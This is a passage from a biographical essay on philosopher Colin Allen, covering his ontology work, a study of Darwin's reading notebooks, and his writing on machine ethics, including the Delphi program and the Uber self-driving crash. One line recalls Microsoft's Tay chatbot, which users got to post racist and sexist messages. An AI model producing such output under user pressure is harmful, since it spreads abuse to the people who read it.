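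The map also has to show which of two related ideas is more general. The team expected general terms to occur with more of the other terms, and to be spread more evenly among them. They measured this with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a term's pairings that are with term i. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "philosophy of mind" and "Chinese room" each occur with four other terms. If the pairings of "philosophy of mind" split evenly, its entropy is 2 bits. If 85% of the pairings of "Chinese room" are with "artificial intelligence" and 5% are with each of the others, its entropy is only about 0.85 bits, so "philosophy of mind" looks more general. *A dynamic ontology for a dynamic reference work* (2007) introduced a new measure of relatedness that the team found particularly helpful for predicting such hierarchies.

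Relations between ideas can't be determined from counts like these alone, so the next step was to ask the experts. Niepert, Buckner and Allen (2008), in *Answer Set Programming on Expert Feedback to Populate and Extend Dynamic Ontologies*, described two questions for authors who were finishing an entry. The first asked how related two ideas are, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (highly related). The second asked whether one is more general than the other, or whether they are equally general or impossible to compare. Authors needed to know philosophy to answer, but nothing about ontologies.

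A logic program then combined the answers, using rules that draw a conclusion from evidence unless there is stronger evidence against it. For example, suppose philosophers say that neural networks are strongly related to both connectionism and artificial intelligence, and more specific than either. This is evidence for placing neural networks directly under both. But connectionism is already under artificial intelligence on the map, so the program places neural networks only under connectionism. Readers can still reach neural networks from artificial intelligence by going through connectionism, and the map has fewer lines. The program also adds links between closely related ideas in different branches, such as cognitive science and artificial intelligence.

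Philosophers often disagree, so the program has rules for handling conflicting answers. If one philosopher says that idea A is more general than B and another says the reverse, the program treats the ideas as incomparable and places neither under the other. If they disagree only about how related the ideas are, it uses the highest rating. Niepert and colleagues reasoned that experts are more likely to overlook a connection than to invent one. That is plausible for specialists, but the rule also lets one overenthusiastic rater outweigh everyone else.

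This mattered more once people outside the encyclopedia could contribute. In *The World is Not Flat* (2008), Allen, Buckner and Niepert discussed how to manage contributors with different levels of expertise. In the scheme Allen and colleagues presented, the encyclopedia's authors and editors count as experts in their own areas. The program can rely on other people's answers if those people have agreed well with the experts and no expert contradicts them. An expert's answer therefore prevails over an amateur's even when the amateur is right, as in most reference works.

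In a first trial, several people made about 2,000 judgements on the philosophy of language, science and mind, and the program needed about a second to process the facts. This showed that the method was fast, but not that the resulting map was right. The team later proposed two kinds of score to evaluate such a map. Violation scores measure how far its relations conflict with the word statistics, and volatility scores measure how unstable its structure is. A low violation score is only limited evidence that a map is right, because the statistics could be wrong, which is why the team had asked philosophers for help.

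The project's first federal grant, in 2007, was $29,800. The National Endowment for the Humanities gave it $400,000 in 2009 and almost $180,000 in 2011. Germany's research foundation also gave €126,400 in 2011 for Niepert's part of the work in Mannheim. The encyclopedia credits InPhO with improving its cross-references, its topic classification and the organisation of its bibliographies.

### Darwin's reading

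InPhO began with a list of philosophical terms, but Allen's later work used topic models, which don't require one. A topic model is a statistical model that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups. In a collection of Victorian books, one group might include "strata", "fossil" and "rock", and another "ship", "island" and "harbour". A geologist's travel book might be 60% the first group and 40% the second. Allen and his colleagues in Xi'an used this method on their collection of Chinese classics.

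In *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015) applied it to Charles Darwin's reading. Darwin listed the books he read from 1837 to 1860, the years leading up to *On the Origin of Species* and just after it. The team found the full text of 665 of the 687 English non-fiction titles he mentioned and analysed 647 reading records. They wanted to know when Darwin read more on familiar subjects (exploitation) and when he turned to new ones (exploration).

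Their main model had 80 topics. To measure how surprising a new book would be, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of topic i in the new book and pᵢ is its share in what Darwin had read before. If the mixtures are identical, D is zero. Suppose there are only two topics, and Darwin goes from a book that is 90% geology and 10% travel to one that is half and half. D is then about 0.74 bits. It is large when the new book dwells on something that was rare before.

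The team compared each book with the one just before it and with the average of everything Darwin had read so far. The two comparisons can give different results. If he had alternated between philosophy and travel for years, each book would be very unlike the last, but neither subject would be new to him.

On average, each book Darwin read differed from the previous one by 10.78 bits. When the team shuffled the books at random, never placing one before its publication date, the average was 11.41. He therefore tended to stay with a subject somewhat more than chance would predict. But always choosing the most similar unread book would have lowered the average to 2.11.

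Darwin's habits also changed. The table gives his average surprise, in bits, in each period relative to the shuffled orders. Negative numbers indicate exploitation and positive numbers indicate exploration.

| Period | Compared with the previous book | Compared with all earlier books |
|---|---|---|
| Writing up the *Beagle* voyage, 1837–46 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| Studying barnacles, 1846–54 | −0.96 | −0.06 |
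| Working on the species theory, 1854–60 | +0.32 | +0.26 |

The clearest change is in the last period, when Darwin ranged widely by both measures. Murdock and colleagues also describe the barnacle years as exploration relative to his whole past reading, which seems too strong because the figure rose but stayed slightly below zero.

The team took these dates from Darwin's biography, then used a statistical model to look for changes without them. The model placed one change on 16 September 1854, a week after Darwin recorded that he had begun sorting his notes on species. The evidence for this change is fairly weak, because the data were 14 times as likely with it as without it, and an extra change gives a model more freedom to fit the data anyway. The evidence for a change in May 1846, about four months before he began on barnacles, was much stronger, at 479 to 1.

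Many mathematical models predict the opposite order, with people exploring first and exploiting what they have found later. Murdock and colleagues suggest that Darwin may have done his early exploring before the notebooks begin. Their study does not cover the library of at least 180 titles he had on the *Beagle*. They also found that he read the books listed in the notebooks in a more exploratory order than they were published in, bringing together ideas that had appeared far apart in time.

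The paper acknowledges that comparing each book only with the previous one assumes that Darwin's choices depended only on the book he had just read, though his longer-term memory probably mattered too. The topic model is also limited because it treats a book as a "bag of words" and ignores their order. Two books could use much the same vocabulary even if one defended the view that species never change and the other attacked it. The model would then measure almost no surprise in going from one to the other, even if the second book greatly surprised Darwin.

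## How he came to machine ethics and what he has argued since

The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* wrote to Allen because of his logic software and let him write about anything he liked. While looking for a subject, he read a remark by an AI pioneer who wanted philosophers to explain how to build machines that act ethically. Allen checked what philosophers had written about this and found very little. When he told the story to Carnegie Council in 2022, he could no longer find the remark and said only that it came from somebody like Marvin Minsky or John McCarthy. In 2010, he had remembered it as an item on a list of topics where philosophers could help.

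He soon felt out of his depth on ethics and asked Varner to join him. With Zinser, they published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in 2000. The title, which Allen later called pretentious, plays on Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*. An artificial moral agent is a machine that can take moral considerations into account when choosing among actions.

### Computing right and wrong

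Allen first asked a technical question, whether a computer could work out what an ethical theory requires it to do. For example, a household robot might have to decide whether to stop a leaking pipe by taking the only wrench that fits, which belongs to a neighbour who is out.

For a utilitarian such as Jeremy Bentham, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The robot would have to work out the value of each action a that is open to it, which it could write as

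V(a) = Σ p(o|a) × [u₁(o) + u₂(o) + …],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Here p(o|a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the gains or losses for everyone that outcome affects. The formula is simple, but the list of outcomes has no natural end. The neighbour may need the wrench that evening, miss a job without it and lose a customer. If every event could turn out in only ten ways, following the chain for 12 steps would already give a trillion outcomes. The robot could stop sooner, but it can't know whether what it left out mattered.

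Under Kant's theory, the robot doesn't have to add up consequences, but it may act only on a principle that it could will everyone to follow. If everyone took tools whenever they needed them, people would lock their tools away and nobody could borrow any, so the principle of taking tools when you need them fails. To work this out, the robot needs to know a great deal about how people behave. It also has to choose how to word its principle, because a narrower one, such as "Take a tool to stop a flood, and return it the same day", might well pass.

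People don't do these calculations either. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked how a theory that no computer can run could be enough to guide a person.

Allen, Varner and Zinser also wanted a way to tell whether a machine had succeeded. In Alan Turing's test, a judge puts questions to a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. A moral Turing test would limit the conversation to morality. Because this would still reward a machine for talking well, they considered another version in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's actions and one of a machine's. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than would be expected by chance.

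A machine could fail this test by behaving better than people do, and the standard may also be too low, since a machine could pass by behaving as badly as they do. Allen and his two co-authors therefore proposed a comparative version, in which the judge says whether the human or the machine acted more morally. This version doesn't penalize a machine for behaving too well, but a machine that usually does better than people could still occasionally do something terrible.

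*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) applied both ideas to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Without knowing the source, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4. They rated the model's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. But when asked which ones came from a computer, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were too good. The study covered only what GPT-4 wrote, and people may prefer the defence of a worse decision because it is better written.

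### *Moral Machines*

Allen published a second paper on the subject, "Calculated Morality", in a 2002 volume co-edited by Iva Smit, a consultant in the Netherlands with a doctorate in psychology. By 2005 he, Smit and Wallach were writing together. In *Why Machine Ethics?* they asked which way a driverless train's computer should steer if five workers were on one track and a child was on the other.

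They also gave an example from a drive Allen made from Texas to California. He didn't use one of his credit cards until he tried to buy fuel near the Pacific. The card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious because it was almost 2,000 miles from his home, and blocked the card. He had to phone someone to unblock it. This did him little harm, but an automated medical system might refuse someone a life-saving operation in much the same way. Allen and his colleagues thought machines were already making decisions that affected people without being able to take the harm into account.

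This work led to *Moral Machines* in 2009. Allen and Wallach described machines by their autonomy, or how much they do without human oversight, and their sensitivity to what matters morally. If the robot with the leaking pipe may take tools only from its owner's cabinet, its programmers have settled the moral question in advance. Allen and Wallach called this operational morality. It works as long as the programmers can foresee the situations the robot will meet. A robot that moves between houses needs functional morality, the ability to detect that the wrench belongs to somebody and take that into account when it chooses. Allen told his interviewer in 2010 that the line between the two isn't sharp, and that functional morality may fall well short of full human moral agency.

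They considered three ways of building such a robot.

In a top-down approach, programmers start from an ethical theory or explicit rules, such as "never borrow a tool without asking". Anyone can see what the rule requires, and the robot can cite it to explain what it did. But if water is pouring through the ceiling and the neighbour who owns the right tool doesn't answer the phone, the robot will let the house flood. The programmers can add an exception for emergencies, but then they have to define an emergency.

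In a bottom-up approach, the robot learns from examples, or its behaviour evolves, without stated rules. It might train on thousands of cases of borrowing that people have judged acceptable or not. It can then respond sensibly to a flood that nobody described to it. But if it takes the wrong thing, its owner may never find out why.

Allen and Wallach favoured a hybrid approach, which combines trained responses with later evaluation against explicit principles. For example, a robot might take a neighbour's wrench because its training makes that seem acceptable, then learn the next day that the neighbour, a plumber, had to turn down a job. It would check what happened against principles about welfare and property, then retrain its responses or revise the principles. Allen compared the approach with Aristotle's ethics, in which people become good partly by training their habits. He admitted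 that the last step is a very hard problem, and perhaps where the project slides into science fiction.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed something similar for battlefield robots. His "ethical governor" checks an action before the robot carries it out, and his "ethical adaptor" updates the robot's constraints if the robot turns out to have broken a rule. Allen thought his own idea was closer to the adaptor. But Arkin assumed that the rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, were known and fixed. That assumption is easier to defend on a well-defined battlefield than in a neighbour's garage.

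The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thought even this gave principles too large a role. He was replying to *The Future of Moral Machines* (Allen, 2011), a *New York Times* essay that the National Humanities Center also put up for discussion. Dancy argued that competent people can tell case by case whether somebody was negligent, although no general criteria settle it. He thought a machine should respond as a wise person would, whether or not it follows principles. Allen largely agreed. He said ethical theories may mainly serve to identify features by which to judge actions afterwards, such as their effect on welfare. A feature that mattered in one case may or may not matter in the next. He also thought no higher principle could settle every conflict between rules of thumb based on such features.

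That leaves a gap in the hybrid approach. If the robot's choice was good for welfare but bad for property rights, the robot can't determine from the principles alone whether to retrain. Somebody has to judge, but the robot was meant to do that without constant supervision.

Some companies now combine trained judgement with rules. An article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, quotes the AI company Anthropic as wanting its Claude models to have good values and "practical wisdom", along with some hard constraints on what they may never do. This resembles a hybrid, but the system must not revise the hard constraints for itself.

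### Did animals lead him to machines?

Allen told his interviewer in 2010 that he had at first treated animal minds and machine minds as separate projects, though both raise the question of what something without language, or without a body, can understand. The invitation and the lost remark had nothing to do with animals.

He did find connections later. Animals that share food or groom each other don't always need an immediate return, and Allen thought early play might help them build something like trust. People go further and trust strangers, usually without harm and without much reasoning. A robot would have to fit into this mix of long relationships and brief dealings, and be "pro-social, but not foolishly so". He expected some of what researchers learn about animals to carry over to robot design. For example, they could study which human signals dogs attend to and build robots that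 use the same ones.

By 2022 he was more doubtful. When Wallach asked what animal research could offer AI, Allen said that "not very much is transferrable", partly because researchers who compare species still disagree about what to compare.

His example was working memory, which psychologists often describe as a mental workspace with room for a few items. To multiply 123 by 17 in your head, you have to remember that ten times 123 is 1,230 while you work out that seven times 123 is 861, then add the two. Allen thought recent evidence favoured a different view, in which working memory depends on how well someone can stay on a task and return to it after an interruption. He had come to this view through his archaeological project on human ancestors, who seem to have kept at some tasks for hours. He argued that an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to handle the full range of problems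 people do, would need the same ability. It would also have to notice when an interruption bears on the task it has put aside, which an ordinary operating system doesn't do when it switches between programs.

The link is real but came afterwards, and it consists more of questions and methods than of designs an engineer could copy. The signature testing that Allen and his colleagues proposed the same year is a good example, because it takes a method for comparing animals and applies it to machines.

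### People and machines together

The criticism of *Moral Machines* that Allen took most seriously came from Deborah Johnson, who works on computer ethics. As Wallach recalled it for Carnegie Council, she asked why the book concentrated on autonomous machines, since machines work within arrangements of people and technology, and people often decide what the machines are for. She thought it would be better to design the whole arrangement well. In the case of the wrench, the neighbours could agree on who may borrow what and give the robot a number to call.

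Allen and Wallach replied to about half a dozen criticisms in a 2011 chapter called "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?" By Allen's account, they said that the book had not really dealt with Johnson's criticism but had already dealt with the others in some way.

He accepted much of her argument but didn't give up on better machines. He was struck that people do most of the adapting. Google once had a web game in which a neural network tried to guess what visitors were drawing. After each round the site showed drawings that the network had recognised, and a friend of Allen's began to draw like that without realising it. She told him that the network got better while she used it, but it wasn't learning from her. This is harmless in a game, but a bank clerk or a driver could adjust to a machine's weaknesses in the same way and stop noticing them.

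He also defended using the word "autonomy" for machines. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition reserve it for beings that reflect on their own reasons, which no machine of the time did. Allen used it in a more ordinary sense, for acting without anyone checking each decision. People were letting machines do this, though nobody leaves a small child unwatched for long. Johnson could answer that this only describes how people supervise machines, and that they should supervise them better. Allen replied that the technical and social solutions have to go together.

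Allen and Wallach disagreed about whether a machine could ever be a full moral agent, and they left the disagreement out of the book. Allen, whom Wallach called "kind of a functionalist," thinks that what matters is how a system works, whatever it is made of, so building a full moral agent should be possible in principle. Wallach doubts that engineers can put some of the higher abilities involved into a computer. He said in 2022 that the omission was perhaps one of the book's greatest failings, and Allen had heard from several readers who wished the two of them had argued it out.

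### Delphi and machine wisdom

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which has no connection with Colin Allen, put a program called Delphi online. (On the podcast, Wallach mistakenly attributes Delphi to OpenAI.) Anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict. Its developers had taken descriptions of situations from sources such as novels and advice columns, paid people online to judge them, and trained a neural network on the results.

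Users soon found Delphi's weaknesses. It classed mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children as wrong. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save others. The answer was no for saving one person, yes for 100, and no again for 101. Allen and Karlan wrote for Carnegie Council that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or even $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Allen also got the answer that putting a system like Delphi on the internet was unacceptable.

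Allen and Karlan had two main complaints. The first was that the developers should have expected trouble, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours in 2016 after users got it to post racist and sexist messages. The second was that the developers, using terms from the debate Allen had helped to start, had rejected the top-down approach in favour of the bottom-up one without considering a hybrid. Allen put some of the blame on philosophers, telling Carnegie Council that they hedge too much and concentrate on hard cases, so engineers get little clear advice from them.

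The first complaint is hard to dispute. The second is less well supported, because Delphi's mistakes show only that one bottom-up system was poor. The potato verdict was gone a few versions later, and in 2024 people preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to human ones. But OpenAI also used written rules to train GPT-4, so its success doesn't show that examples alone are enough.

By then Allen was more interested in the people who build and use such systems, the subject of his project with Karlan, "Machine Wisdom". *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (Karlan and Allen, 2022) begins with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car had been driving well, and the employee was mostly looking at her phone. When a woman crossed the road with her bicycle, the car's software tried several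 times to classify her but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The employee reacted too late, and the car killed the pedestrian.

Karlan and Allen define practical wisdom as mainly two things. The first is broad knowledge and skill, and the second is awareness of one's own limits and of where the situation could go wrong, with a sensible strategy for dealing with both. They followed psychologists who break wisdom into parts that people can learn one field at a time, whereas many philosophers have treated it as an ideal that hardly anyone reaches. They left open how much ethics the concept has to include, though they wanted users to learn about the ethical issues their decisions raise.

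Uber's designers should have planned for the software to misclassify things and for the supervisor to grow bored. A wise user of a loan program would know that it may discriminate against minority applicants, review some of its refusals, and test it on difficult cases before relying on it. Allen suggested that buyers of self-driving cars could train in a simulator, as pilots do, to experience the situations in which the software fails. He also thought that occasionally surprising users might keep them from becoming complacent.

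It is easier to see how this would help someone designing a system than someone using it. The Uber employee may have known that the car could make mistakes, but she needed to stay alert through hours in which it made none, and knowing one's limits doesn't guarantee that. A loan officer may likewise know that a program is unreliable but have no time to check its decisions.

### What he expects of AI

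Allen has usually avoided predictions, but in 2010 he said he was more pessimistic than those who expected machine intelligence to take off within 25 to 30 years. He would still be "very surprised" if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren were not living among robots that could do anything a person can, physically or mentally. In his 2011 essay he was sceptical about the "singularity", the idea that machines will suddenly pass a threshold into superhuman intelligence. He thought making AI friendly to people would take considerable scientific progress. According to his curriculum vitae, in 2012 he published a commentary on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay about friendly AI and, with Wallach, another on Steve Omohundro's essay about "rationally-shaped" AI.

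He has also said that he can be too cautious. *Moral Machines* described the poor state of speech recognition, and he had not expected a mass-market product as soon as 2011, when Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone. He still found that Siri made a lot of mistakes.

In May 2022 he made a similar point about language models. He said GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was "hopeless" if left to run. It rambled, lost track of what it had written and couldn't detect its own contradictions, and people were publishing only its best passages. He has also told the University of Pittsburgh that AI "has no capacity to detect inconsistencies", so its makers have to do that kind of thinking.

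His later published work on language models is about how to use them. In *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), four groups of researchers gave different answers to the title question. Allen's group, led by Marco Marelli, asked scientists to use the models responsibly and to be open about what the models had contributed.

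In August 2025 Adam Ford interviewed him at length about AI. One heading in Ford's list of topics is "Humans can update beliefs in ways that current LLMs (large language models) can't". That would fit Allen's earlier doubts, but the wording is Ford's. Other headings cover whether AI could be more moral than people and whether it will care about ethics.

Allen's claim that language models can't stay on task described GPT-3 fairly but is now out of date. By late 2026, models working as agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, which they couldn't have done if they forgot what they were doing after a few paragraphs. Such tasks also require putting one problem aside to fix another and then going back to the first, which is close to the ability he had said nobody yet knew how to build fully.
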